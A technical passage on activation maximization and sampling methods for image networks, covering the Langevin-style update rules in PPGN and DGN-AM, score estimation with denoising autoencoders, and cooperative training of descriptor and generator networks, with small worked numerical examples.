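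A simple case shows the size of this error. If the true distribution of a single number h is standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, its score is −h, so each step of size ε multiplies h by (1 − ε) and adds noise of variance 2ε. The chain's long-run variance is then 1/(1 − ε/2), which is 1.053 for ε = 0.1, about 5% too high, and 2 for ε = 1. Running the chain for longer with a constant step doesn't remove the error, but gradually shrinking the step does in theory.

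The other change gives each term its own multiplier:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term makes the image look more like a typical image of any class, while the ε₂ term makes the classifier more confident in the chosen class. The ε₃ term moves the image at random, so that the chain can visit different examples. (In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues swap the names ε₁ and ε₂, which is why the classifier's term had ε₁ in the survey's version of the DGN-AM update.)

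Nguyen and colleagues separated the multipliers mainly because it worked better. They also borrow a theoretical reason from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a related method that estimates each gradient from a small random portion of the data. This makes the gradient itself noisy, so the usual link between step size and added noise no longer holds. The argument is weak for a PPGN chain, because the networks are frozen while the chain runs and the same image gives the same gradient every time.

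Separate multipliers change the distribution that the chain samples from. If the steps are small and ε₃ is above zero, it is approximately proportional to

[p(x)^ε₁ p(y|x)^ε₂]^(2/ε₃²)

Setting ε₁ = ε₂ = ε₃²/2 recovers p(x)p(y|x). The ratio ε₂/ε₁ sets the classifier's weight relative to the prior. A ratio of 10 has the same effect as requiring ten independent classifiers to all assign the label. The exponent outside the brackets acts as an inverse temperature, so the distribution contracts around its highest peaks as ε₃ shrinks.

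According to the supplementary materials, adjusting the noise and step size separately means sampling from "a slightly different distribution". The size of the difference depends on the settings, which researchers choose by looking at the images. The instructions for the published code, which CreateAMind (2018) reprinted in *最强生成模型PPGN代码开放*, recommend trying a range of multipliers for each new condition network. In their examples for ε₁, the images follow the class at the default of 10⁻⁵ and become more abstract at 10⁻³, and at 10⁻¹ the class gradient no longer affects the chain. The same classifier therefore yields different images depending on ε₁, a setting unrelated to what the classifier learned.

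### Earlier methods as special cases

The three-term rule also describes most earlier forms of activation maximization, with one or two of the terms missing:

| Method | What it changes | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | pixels | (0, 1, 0) | none |
| Ascent with L2 decay | pixels | (λ, 1, 0) | Gaussian |
| DGN-AM | latent code | (λ, 1, 0) | Gaussian on the code, plus the generator |
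| PPGN, best-performing version | latent code | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) | learned for the code, plus the generator |

Searching without a prior is equivalent to searching with a flat prior, under which every image is equally probable. Nearly all possible images look like static, so these searches tend to find fooling images.

L2 decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The log probability of such a prior falls with the square of each pixel value, so its gradient is proportional to −x. With the constants absorbed into λ, the update becomes

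x ← (1 − λ)x + ∂log p(y|x)/∂x

Under this prior, the most probable image is a uniform blank and neighbouring pixels are unrelated, so the prior contains no information about edges or objects. Total variation and blur add some of this information. Jitter has no obvious equivalent as a fixed p(x), so Nguyen and colleagues represent it with a general correction r(x) that replaces the decay term.

DGN-AM applies the same decay to the latent code. Because the generator always draws the same image from the same code, the chain can run entirely on codes:

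p(h|y) ∝ p(h) p(y|G(h))

The generator acts as one prior. A second prior, p(h), determines which codes the chain tends to visit. In DGN-AM, p(h) is a single Gaussian combined with the clipping.

None of these earlier methods adds noise, so any variety in their results has to come from different starting points.

### Logit, softmax and log softmax

The sampler needs the gradient of log p(y|x), whereas DGN-AM and most earlier work followed the gradient of the logit. With S_c for the logit of the chosen class and P_c for its softmax probability, the possible gradients are:

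- **Logit:** ∂S_c/∂x
- **Softmax:** P_c (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x)
- **Log softmax:** ∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x

The softmax gradient is the log-softmax gradient multiplied by P_c, the probability of the class, so the two point in the same direction. At the start of a search, P_c may be one in a million. The softmax gradient is then a millionth as long as the log-softmax gradient, and a search that follows the softmax gradient barely moves.

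Simonyan and colleagues suspected that lowering the logits of other classes made their softmax images less clear. But the log-softmax gradient also lowers those logits, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it works well. They suggest that badly scaled steps caused the poor images. This is the better explanation, although the evidence for it is image quality judged by eye.

A different weakness of the logit gradient is that it doesn't fade as the classifier becomes certain. As P_c approaches one, the log-softmax gradient approaches zero and the prior has more influence on the sample, whereas the logit gradient keeps adding more of whatever raises the logit.

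For a hidden unit, the 2019 survey applies the softmax across all the units in its layer, which favours images that activate the chosen unit more than the others. However, hidden units are not trained to compete in this way, so the resulting "probability" measures how selectively an image activates the unit and can't be read as the chance of a label.

### A one-dimensional example

With a latent code of just one number, it is possible to calculate where the chain goes. Let the prior be a standard normal distribution, so that codes near zero are the most typical, and let the classifier be

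p(y|h) = sigmoid(2(h − 2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(h − 2)))

The classifier gives the label a probability of 0.5 at h = 2, with higher probabilities above that and lower ones below. The average probability over codes drawn from the prior is about 0.07, so the class is fairly rare.

The prior's score is −h, and the gradient of log p(y|h) is 2(1 − p(y|h)). Without noise, the update is

h ← h − ε₁h + 2ε₂(1 − p(y|h))

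The chain starts at h = 0 with both multipliers at 0.1. The prior contributes nothing at zero, and the classifier's gradient is 1.96, so the code moves to about 0.20. The prior now pulls the code back slightly, so the next step is shorter and ends at 0.37. The steps continue to shrink until the chain settles near h = 1.48, where the two terms cancel and p(y|h) is about 0.26.

So at the most probable code for this class, the classifier gives the label a probability below one half. It would favour the label for codes above 2, but those are so rare under the prior that a code nearer the centre is more probable overall, despite its lower classifier score. Even a sampler that works correctly can therefore produce images that the classifier would not assign to the requested class.

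Raising ε₂/ε₁ to 10 moves the resting point to about 2.89, where p(y|h) is 0.86. The example looks much more like its class but is less typical. In a PPGN, the class has no effect on the chain at a ratio of 10, so the effect of a ratio in one model is little help in predicting its effect in another. The effect also depends on the lengths of the two gradients.

Without a prior, the chain never settles, because the classifier's gradient shrinks but stays positive. With ε₂ = 0.1, the code reaches about 5.0 after 1,000 steps and 6.1 after 10,000, farther out than almost any sample from the prior. If the logit gradient, which is always 2, replaces the log-probability gradient, the chain settles if there is a prior, but at h = 2 for a ratio of 1 and at h = 20 for a ratio of 10.

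If we return both multipliers to 0.1 and add noise of the size that Langevin dynamics requires, the chain no longer stops at 1.48. The noise has a variance of 0.2, so a typical random push is about 0.45. The distribution the chain should reproduce has a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.80, with about 69% of samples between 0.6 and 2.2. Without the accept/reject test, the chain's spread will be slightly too wide, but the chain will visit the entire range. With a noise level of 10⁻¹⁷, the chain would stay at 1.48 and vary only in the seventeenth decimal place.

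### How random the PPGN sampler is

The best-performing version of PPGN uses ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Langevin dynamics requires a standard deviation of about 0.0045 for a step size of 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 for a step size of 1, so the actual noise is too small by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. The numbers in an fc6 code average around 10, and double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish 10 from 10 + 10⁻¹⁷, so the noise would be lost in rounding except where a number is extremely close to zero.

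By contrast, the PPGN variant that works on pixels adds noise of roughly the right size for its prior. Nguyen and colleagues folded the variance of the prior's training noise into the multiplier ε₁, so an ε₁ of 1 corresponds to a step of about 655 along the score. The noise matching that step would have a standard deviation of 36, and they used 25.6.

They write that the best-performing version needs some noise to count as a proper sampler, but that an "infinitesimally small" amount gave better and more varied images. They expected this because that version's prior was trained without noise. Larger amounts often made the images worse and did not necessarily speed up mixing. These results support using so little noise to get good pictures, but they do not make the procedure a sampler for p(h|y). The chain is better described as a nearly deterministic search with a random start.

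Yet the images change a great deal along the chain, which the project page for *Plug & Play Generative Networks* describes as "a bit weird and surprising". Noise is probably not the reason. Nguyen and colleagues reran DGN-AM for comparison with the same noise (ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷) but without the learned prior (the ε₁ term), and it mixed much more slowly. The prior must therefore account for most of the difference. It need not behave like the gradient of any fixed energy, and if it doesn't, the chain may have no peak to settle at. Large steps that repeatedly overshoot a peak could also keep the chain moving.

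Some implementations of gradient ascent rescale every step to a fixed length. This would keep a chain moving even without noise, but the PPGN update rule doesn't include it. Rescaling also could not restore the balance between noise and gradients that Langevin dynamics requires, because it scales both by the same factor.

So if a fifth of PPGN's "bell pepper" images show sliced peppers, we can't conclude that sliced peppers make up a fifth of the distribution that the classifier and the prior define together. For one display of variety, Nguyen and colleagues also filtered the images. They ran ten chains of 200 steps, discarded every image with a class probability below 0.97, and showed 400 of the rest. In the one-dimensional example, only about one correct sample in 750 would pass that filter. Even without correct sampling, the images show that the classifier responds strongly to sliced peppers,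 which is often what a researcher wants to know.

Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud (2016), in *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference*, came much closer to a true sampler. They ran MALA on the DGN-AM generator and classifiers, with the accept/reject test and noise of the required size. They also tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the chain momentum. Both needed about 6,000 iterations, compared with 200 for DGN-AM. The images looked realistic without clipping, and some had more varied content, such as a beacon at sunset.

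Noise may not be the only reason the samplers work without clipping. Xu and colleagues found that the noiseless search could also do without it if it ran for several thousand iterations. They also used the discriminator of a separate GAN to estimate the probability that each image was real. The average log probability was −6.00 for DGN-AM with clipping, −7.96 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and −9.79 for MALA. The gap between DGN-AM and MALA corresponds to a factor of more than 40 in probability, although Xu and colleagues describe the values as very close. MALA with clipping scored highest, at −5.53, but this is still a probability of only about 0.4%.

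The prior may be a larger problem than the sampler. Under this prior, each number in the code follows a standard normal distribution, so about half the numbers would be negative and very few would exceed 3. The fc6 codes of real photographs are never negative and average about 10. Even an exact sampler would therefore draw codes very different from those of photographs.

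## Plug and Play Generative Networks: learned priors and interchangeable classifiers

Even an accurate sampler gives poor results if its prior favours the wrong codes, as DGN-AM's Gaussian prior does. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) replaced that prior with priors learned from photographs. The sampler needs only the score of an image or code, not its probability, and a denoising network can estimate the score.

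### How a denoiser estimates the score

A denoising autoencoder is a network R that learns to clean up corrupted data. Each training step takes an image x, adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every number in it, and passes the result through the network. The loss compares the output with the clean image:

L = average of ‖R(x + noise) − x‖²

Copying the input would leave the noise in place, so the network has to learn which clean images could plausibly have produced a noisy one. *Representation Learning* (2012) describes this geometrically. Real images lie close to a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible images. Random noise nearly always moves an image off this surface, and the network learns to move it back. The correction R(x) − x therefore points towards more probable images nearby, much as the score does.

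Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the two agree when the noise is small. With squared error, the best possible denoiser outputs an average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, with more weight on the likelier ones. As σ approaches zero, that average approaches x + σ²∇log p(x), which gives

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

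The accuracy of the approximation is easy to calculate when h is a single number with a standard normal distribution. The true score is then −h. The best denoiser shrinks its input to h/(1 + σ²), so the estimated score is −h/(1 + σ²), which is about 1% too small for σ = 0.1 and half the true value for σ = 1. However, this estimate is the exact score of the noisy data, which has a normal distribution with variance 1 + σ². *Learning Generative Models using Denoising Density Estimators* (2020) gives the general rule that, at any noise level, the best denoiser provides the exact score of the original distribution blurred by the noise.

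This blurring matters more when the data fall into separate groups. Suppose half of all codes equal −1 and the other half equal 1. When σ is below 1, the blurred distribution has two peaks. When σ is 1 or more, it has a single peak at zero, and the denoiser's corrections lead there even though no codes equal zero. For photographs, the equivalent is a blend of two different pictures.

With too little noise, the denoiser trains only on inputs very close to real data, and its corrections elsewhere can point in almost any direction. Alain and Bengio trained denoisers on points along a spiral, and one denoiser had false peaks away from the data, where a sampling chain could get stuck. The correction also shrank to almost nothing halfway between two arms of the spiral. The score is zero at the bottom of a valley in the probability density as well as at a peak, so a denoiser may leave an improbable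 image unchanged.

The proof also assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training. In practice, the corrections may not be the gradient of any energy function. For the spiral network, they could be a gradient only if the encoder and decoder shared their weights, but Alain and Bengio got better results with separate weights. If the corrections are not a gradient, a PPGN chain could keep moving without ever reaching a peak.

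A denoiser can also support the accept/reject test that PPGN leaves out. Summing the estimated score along a line from the current point to the proposed one gives the difference in energy between them. Alain and Bengio ran a sampler with this test on ten-dimensional data, and its samples looked much like the data with a little noise added. *Langevin Cooling for Domain Translation* (2020) reuses the PPGN sampler with a denoising autoencoder, but notes that the chain needs a rejection step to converge.

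### Priors on pixels and on codes

With σ² absorbed into the multiplier ε₁, the update for a latent code is

h ← h + ε₁(R(h) − h) + ε₂ ∂log p(y|G(h))/∂h + N(0, ε₃²)

Nguyen and colleagues tried four learned priors and reran DGN-AM for comparison. The noise levels in the table are standard deviations.

| Version | Denoiser R | Noise in training | (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | convolutional network on pixels | 25.6 | (1, 10⁵, 25.6) |
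| DGN-AM, rerun | none | none | (0, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) |
| PPGN-h | seven-layer network on codes | 1 | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻⁵) |
| Joint PPGN-h | generator followed by encoder | 1 on codes, 4 on pool5 features, 1 on pixels | (10⁻⁵, 1, same noise as in training) |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | generator followed by encoder | none | (10⁻⁵, 1, 10⁻¹⁷) |

PPGN-x works directly on pixels. Its denoiser is a small network that turns an image into features like those in AlexNet's first layer, then turns those features back into an image. Nguyen and colleagues tried several noise levels and chose 25.6, about a tenth of the range of pixel values. The images became blurrier as the chain ran, and they changed only slightly over hundreds of steps.

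The blur is expected from a denoiser trained with this much noise, because the distribution it learns lacks fine detail. Nguyen and colleagues also expected the slow mixing, since earlier work had found that chains move faster through higher-level features than through pixels. But their denoiser was small and was trained on only 25,000 batches of 64 images, little more than one pass through ImageNet. The PPGN-x results are therefore weak evidence against pixel priors in general.

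DGN-AM searches codes without a learned prior. For the comparison, Nguyen and colleagues removed the decay of the code and kept the step size constant so that the chain could run indefinitely. DGN-AM produced much better images than PPGN-x but then kept producing nearly the same image. Its images for "cardoon", a relative of the artichoke, were typically close-ups of one plant against a green background and varied far less than randomly chosen photographs of cardoons.

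PPGN-h adds a denoiser for the codes. Its layers narrow from 4,096 numbers to 500 and then widen again, and larger networks worked no better. The noise was about a tenth of the average fc6 activation. The chain mixed faster than PPGN-x, but the images were about as good and varied as DGN-AM's. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the denoiser learned the distribution of codes poorly.

They had also scaled down the prior's step and the standard deviation of the noise, each by a factor of 10⁵. This left the noise about 450 times smaller than Langevin dynamics requires for the prior's step. That probably does not explain the lack of variety, because the most successful version used far less noise.

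### The generator and encoder as a denoiser

One way to check whether a code is plausible is to generate an image from it and encode that image. If the code describes a possible photograph, the generator G can produce that photograph, and the encoder E will turn it back into nearly the same code. If the code combines features that never occur together, G probably can't produce an image with all of them, and E will return a different code, ideally one closer to those of real photographs. The two networks, which DGN-AM already had, together form an autoencoder for codes, R(h) = E(G(h)), with an image in the middle.

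For Joint PPGN-h, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new generator so that this pair would also remove noise. They added noise to the code, to the image, and to the features in pool5, the encoder's last pooling layer. The noise was about 10% of the average activation for the code and for pool5, and about 1% of the average pixel value for the image. To the pixel, feature and adversarial losses that trained DGN-AM's generator, they added a fourth:

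L_h = ‖ĥ − h‖²

Here h is the fc6 code of the photograph, and ĥ is the code that the encoder gives the generated image.

More noise made training unstable, and adding no noise to the image brought no visible improvement. The encoder stayed frozen, although one could also train both networks together. Joint PPGN-h mixed faster than any other version and produced better images than PPGN-x, DGN-AM and PPGN-h.

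Nguyen and colleagues then removed parts of this design to find out which ones mattered, and arrived at a simpler version with better images. Noiseless Joint PPGN-h has no noise in training and no L_h. Only DGN-AM's three losses remain, so the learned prior needs no additional training. It needs only one more calculation at each step:

1. The generator draws an image from the current code h.
2. The encoder turns that image into a new code, E(G(h)). Subtracting h gives the prior's correction.
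3. The condition network computes the log probability of the chosen class for the same image, and backpropagation gives its gradient with respect to h.
4. The sampler adds 10⁻⁵ times the correction, the full class gradient and a negligible amount of noise to h.

This chain mixed slightly more slowly than Joint PPGN-h.

The theoretical case for Noiseless Joint PPGN-h is weaker, because Alain and Bengio's proof concerns networks trained to remove noise. Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the codes of real photographs, and the generator still reconstructed the photographs well when the noise reached 20% of the average activation. They suggest that the adversarial loss may help by leading the generator to produce similar, realistic images from many different codes. Other possible reasons are that fc6 codes describe the overall content of an image, and that the encoder and generator were trained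 separately. This tolerance of noise means that E(G(h)) is a reasonable repair for a damaged code, but it doesn't show that the correction is proportional to the score.

### Choosing the losses and the weight of the prior

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained with different losses by passing the codes of real photographs through them, without any sampling. Images were blurry without the adversarial loss. Matching pool5 features gave better images than matching fc6 codes or both. The researchers attribute this to fc6 codes representing abstract content, so a generator can match them while getting visible detail wrong.

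This comparison tested reconstruction, and the researchers judged it by eye. A generator can reconstruct photographs well without giving a good estimate of the score. The loss they dropped, L_h, was also the one that trained the pair to recover a clean code from a noisy one, as the theory requires.

"Plug and Play Generative Networks" tests the weight of the prior, ε₁, on chains for the "planetarium" class. With ε₁ = 0, the chain stayed on one image, as in DGN-AM. At small weights, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, it moved from one planetarium to another. At 10⁻¹, the images were generic. If the weight is too small, the chain misses most of a unit's facets, and if it is too large, the images reflect the generator's training photographs more than the classifier.

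Surprisingly, such small weights have a visible effect. With a weight of 10⁻⁵, the prior would close only about 0.2% of the gap between h and E(G(h)) over 200 steps, assuming the gap stayed constant. If the published update rule is complete, most of the chain's movement must come from the class gradient, and it is unclear how such a weak prior counteracts that movement.

One of two possible reasons Nguyen and colleagues give for the quality of the images is the combination of losses. A generator trained with only an adversarial loss may never learn to produce some kinds of image, because it can pass the discriminator with the others. The reconstruction losses penalize these gaps because the generator has to reproduce every training photograph, so the search should miss fewer facets.

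The other possible reason is that the codes come from a network trained with labels, and may therefore describe images by meaningful features. The researchers suggest testing this with codes from a random network or from a simple statistical method. Using a label-trained encoder also complicates the evidence about AlexNet, because when AlexNet is the classifier under study, it also supplies the encoder, and its own features help determine which images count as typical.

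### Measurements from 2017

The supplement to the 2017 conference version compares PPGN's images with real photographs and with images from AC-GAN, a generative adversarial network that takes the desired class as an input. AC-GAN had previously produced the highest-resolution images covering the ImageNet classes.

| Images | Width in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception score | Similarity within a class | Classes above the diversity floor |
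|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | not reported | not reported | 847 of 1,000 |

Inception is a separate ImageNet classifier made by Google. Inception accuracy is the share of images that it assigns to the intended class. The Inception score is high if Inception is confident about each image and its labels cover many classes. MS-SSIM measures how similar pairs of images from the same class are in structure at several scales, so lower values mean more variety. A class is above the diversity floor if its images vary more than those in the least varied class of real ImageNet photographs.

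Inception accuracy is the most informative of these measures for probing. Inception was not used to make the images, so its agreement with AlexNet on about 60% of them suggests that AlexNet's gradients were not just producing images that fool only AlexNet. But Inception was trained on the same photographs as AlexNet and may rely on some of the same misleading cues, such as a typical background.

The supplementary materials describe PPGN and AC-GAN as similarly diverse because 829 of PPGN's classes and 847 of AC-GAN's are at least as varied as the least varied real class, which is a low standard. At the same image size, PPGN's count falls to 770. AC-GAN's higher count is not clearly a strength, because unrecognizable images can also vary widely.

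The average similarity within a class was more than twice as high for PPGN images as for photographs. Sixty randomly chosen PPGN images of volcanoes also varied much less than sixty random photographs. The PPGN images did include snow, forests, smoke and different times of day, so the chain found more than one facet, but not the full range.

### Places and captions

Studying a different network requires replacing only the term for p(y|x). Nguyen and colleagues used the same generator and prior with the Places network from the DGN-AM tests. The images of alleys and hotel rooms looked realistic, although neither is an ImageNet class. The chain could reach such scenes even with a prior learned from ImageNet codes, which is the new result.

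The condition can also be a whole sentence. The researchers used LRCN, a network that writes captions one word at a time. The log probability of a caption is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the image and the words before it:

log p(caption|x) = Σ_t log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}, x)

The gradient of this sum replaces the class gradient. Changing "red car" to "blue car" in the caption, or "oranges" to "a pile of oranges", changed the images accordingly. The system also produced reasonable images for "tarmac", "silhouette" and "woman", which are not ImageNet classes.

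Overall, the images were worse than those for single classes. The system did badly with people and giraffes, and some images were unrecognizable even though their captions scored highly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gradients from 10 to 15 words may conflict, that they may deteriorate while passing through so many layers, and that LRCN may be easy to fool. All three suggestions are plausible, and the failures don't distinguish between them. The generator may also be unable to draw giraffes, in which case a bad picture of one is not evidence about the captioner.

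LRCN's design suggests that it is easy to fool. It receives only AlexNet's 1,000 class probabilities, so two pictures with the same probabilities get the same caption, however different they look. A search for an image that produces a given caption therefore only has to find one with a suitable set of probabilities.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe using DGN-AM to make images that the captioner LRCN would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. The ImageNet generator draws birds well, so it probably wasn't the cause. When the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, LRCN still described a bird, apparently because it had learned to associate branches with birds.

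As with the shuffled video frames, the synthetic images were needed only to suggest the test. It remained unclear whether the association was in the part of LRCN that analyses images or the part that writes sentences. One could check whether AlexNet gives high probabilities to bird classes for the edited photograph. If it doesn't, the sentence-writing part is the more likely source.

Nguyen and colleagues also sampled images to match both a class and part of a real photograph. They removed a random 100-by-100-pixel patch from a photograph 227 pixels wide and restored the surrounding pixels after every step, so that the chain could change only the patch. The chain often filled the gap with a suitable object, but the edges didn't match. Penalizing differences between the generated surroundings and the real ones improved the match. These results suggest that fc6 codes record which object belongs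 in a scene better than the exact position of its edges. The researchers drew a stronger conclusion, that the model "understands" concepts such as bell peppers.

### Facets of hidden units

A PPGN can also use a hidden unit as its condition, and it needs no photographs once its generator is trained. Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 work on facets had needed the 1,000 validation images that most strongly activated each hidden unit. They found several facets for units in every layer, and more in higher layers than in lower ones.

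Nguyen and colleagues tested this on two units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which earlier work had identified as detectors of faces (unit 196) and text (unit 243). They chose the images the same way as in their display for classes. For each unit, they ran ten chains of 200 steps, kept the images that passed a threshold of 0.97, and randomly selected 400 of those. Here the threshold applies to the unit's softmax value, computed across all channels at the same position in the layer.

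An image passes only if the exponential of the unit's activation is at least about 32 times the sum of the exponentials for all the others. An image that excites the unit strongly can still fail if it also excites another channel. The 400 images therefore leave out any facet that this unit shares with others. Successive images in a chain also often resemble each other, so the 400 are not independent samples.

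The images of text for unit 243 were more varied than those from earlier methods. The images for unit 196 included human faces from different angles, with and without hats, as well as masks and dogs' faces. Others contained no face, including one with something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch and several of houses with windows that looked like eye sockets.

The houses suggest that the unit responds to an arrangement of shapes that faces usually have, perhaps two dark areas side by side on a lighter background. If so, "face detector" is a convenient name for the unit but doesn't accurately describe what it computes. Later layers that rely on this unit might also treat the front of a house as evidence of a face. Nguyen and colleagues value such unexpected facets because they can help predict where a network will fail.

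This explanation needs a test on real photographs. If it is correct, houses with two suitably placed windows should excite the unit more than similar houses without them, and covering one window should reduce the response. The synthetic images alone can't show which part of the house matters, because the unit responds to only part of the image and the generator fills in the rest. The generator may have produced a house because windows usually come with walls and a roof, even if the unit responds only to the windows.

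In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that neuroscientists used the ImageNet PPGN to make images for neurons in living macaques. For neurons that earlier experiments had linked to faces, the images showed eyes, which gives the method some support.

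## Cooperative training of a descriptor and a generator

A PPGN takes its score from networks whose training ended before sampling began, and it never computes how probable an image is. Other methods learn an explicit energy function for images and make sampling part of the training. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016) trained two networks together this way in *Cooperative Training of Descriptor and Generator Networks*. The descriptor computes an image's energy, and the generator produces the images from which the descriptor's sampling chains start. A descriptor has almost the same architecture as a classifier, but an ordinary classifier can be read as an energy function only under conditions that most classifiers don't meet.

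### An energy computed from an image

The descriptor's convolutional network f takes an image and outputs a single number, where a classifier would output one logit per class. With Y for the image, its probability is

p(Y) = exp[f(Y)] p₀(Y) / Z

Here p₀ is a reference distribution, usually white noise, in which every pixel value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s². Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Up to a constant, the energy is

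E(Y) = ‖Y‖²/(2s²) − f(Y)

If f were zero everywhere, the model would produce only white noise. Training raises f for images with the features of the training set, which makes them more probable than under the noise alone.

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*, worked out what this implies for the samples. In a network of ReLU units, f changes linearly with the pixels as long as the same units stay active. Let B(Y) be the gradient ∂f/∂Y at the current image. With s = 1, the energy in that region of image space is ½‖Y − B(Y)‖² plus a constant, and a step of Langevin dynamics is

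Y ← Y − (δ²/2)(Y − B(Y)) + δU

where δ sets the step size and U is fresh standard normal noise. Backpropagation builds B(Y) by adding up the patterns of the active filters, so B(Y) is an image made from the network's own filters. Each step moves Y towards this reconstruction, and at a peak of probability the two are identical. PPGN also steps along the gap between a code and its reconstruction, but that gap only estimates the score. In a descriptor with white noise as its reference, the gap is the score.

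A three-layer model of this kind, trained on a single photograph of a texture, generated new images of the same texture. Four-layer models, trained on about ten aligned pictures of an object, generated pictures of similar objects.

The descriptor learns by maximum likelihood, which means raising the average log probability L of the training images. With θ for the network's weights, the gradient is

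∂L/∂θ = (average of ∂f/∂θ over real images) − (average of ∂f/∂θ over samples from the model)

The first term raises f for real images, and the second, which comes from Z, lowers f for images sampled from the current model. Each update changes the model, so the next update needs new samples, and the Langevin chains that produce them are slow.

### Drafts, revisions and MCMC teaching

A generator can produce images without a chain. In CoopNets, the method of Xie and colleagues, it has the form

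Y = g(X) + ε

where X is the latent code (h in the earlier formulas), drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ε is noise with variance σ² in each pixel. Most of their image generators use codes of 100 numbers. Unlike DGN-AM's fc6 codes, these are easy to draw at random.

Training this generator on photographs is harder, because nobody knows which code belongs to which photograph. If the codes were known, the gradient for the generator's weights α would be

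∂L/∂α = average of (1/σ²)(Y − g(X)) ∂g/∂α

Ordinary regression adjusts the generator's weights until each code produces its image. Without the codes, training would have to run a second Langevin chain for every photograph to find a code that reproduces it.

CoopNets avoid both slow chains by having each network supply what the other needs. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw random codes X̂. The generator turns them into draft images Ŷ.
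2. Starting from each draft, run a fixed number of Langevin steps on the descriptor's energy. The results are the revised images Ỹ.
3. Update the descriptor with the gradient above, using the revised images as the samples from the model.
4. Update the generator by regression, so that each code X̂ produces the revised image Ỹ instead of the draft.

In the fourth step, called MCMC teaching, the generator learns to produce in one pass the images that the chains made by revising its earlier output. The next round's chains start from the generator's new output. In the experiments on object categories, each chain ran for only ten steps during training, but the generator accumulated the effects of 1,000 rounds. The generator never receives photographs directly, so it learns about them only through the descriptor.

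The regression reuses the draft's code for the revised image, which is a shortcut because another code may fit the revised image better. A more rigorous version also runs a few Langevin steps on the code, starting from X̂. Xie and colleagues tried this, saw no significant improvement, and used the shortcut in their experiments.

### The argument that both networks reach the data

The theoretical case for CoopNets uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only if the two are the same. Let p be the descriptor's distribution and q the generator's, and let Mq be the distribution of the revised images. The descriptor's update reduces

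KL(data ‖ p) − KL(Mq ‖ p)

with Mq held fixed, and the generator's update reduces

KL(Mq ‖ q)

with the revised images again held fixed. Now suppose that training has settled and neither network changes any more. If the generator has infinite capacity, meaning that it can represent any distribution, it can reduce its own divergence to zero. Then q = Mq, so the Langevin steps leave the generator's distribution as it is. The only distribution that they leave unchanged is the descriptor's, and therefore q = p. The second term in the descriptor's objective is now zero as well, which leaves KL(data ‖ p). Minimizing that is maximum likelihood, so the descriptor fits the data as well as it can and the generator matches the descriptor.

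The argument assumes infinite capacity, which no real generator has, and doesn't show that training converges. It also leaves out the error that finite Langevin steps introduce. Xie and colleagues leave the analysis of finite networks to later work. *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* (2025) points out that the descriptor's objective is a lower bound on KL(data ‖ p), because it subtracts a quantity that can't be negative. Revising the drafts tightens this bound. The paper also suggests that the generator's objective may help against mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image, but notes that it requires sampling the codes that fit each revised image. The CoopNets experiments left out this computationally demanding step.

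### A one-dimensional calculation

A toy case shows what the shortcut can do. Let each "image" be a single number, and let the descriptor be fixed at a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1. With one Langevin step per round and δ² = 0.2, the revision is

Y ← Y − 0.1(Y − 5) + noise of variance 0.2

The generator is linear, g(X) = a + bX, and starts with a = 0 and b = 1. Its drafts have a mean of 0, and the revised numbers have a mean of 0.5. Regression on the known codes therefore sets a to 0.5. The next round raises a to 0.95, and later rounds move it closer to 5.

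The slope b changes too. The step multiplies every draft's distance from 5 by 0.9, so two drafts also end up 0.9 times as far apart. The Langevin noise restores the spread of the revised numbers, but it has nothing to do with the codes, and the regression can't reproduce it through b. The slope shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in every round:

| Rounds | Mean a | Slope b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
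| 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 4.39 | 0.12 |

After 20 rounds the generator's mean output is nearly right, but the generator gives almost the same number for every code, so the variation in its drafts comes almost entirely from the fixed noise ε.

Inferring the codes again prevents this. With σ = 0.3, a value from the CoopNets experiments, and codes drawn exactly from those that fit each revised number, the slope after the first round is still 0.999. However, the mean moves only to 0.04 instead of 0.5. Higher inferred codes can account for most of the upward shift in the revised numbers, so a changes little. In this example, the more rigorous version of the algorithm therefore preserves variety but learns much more slowly.

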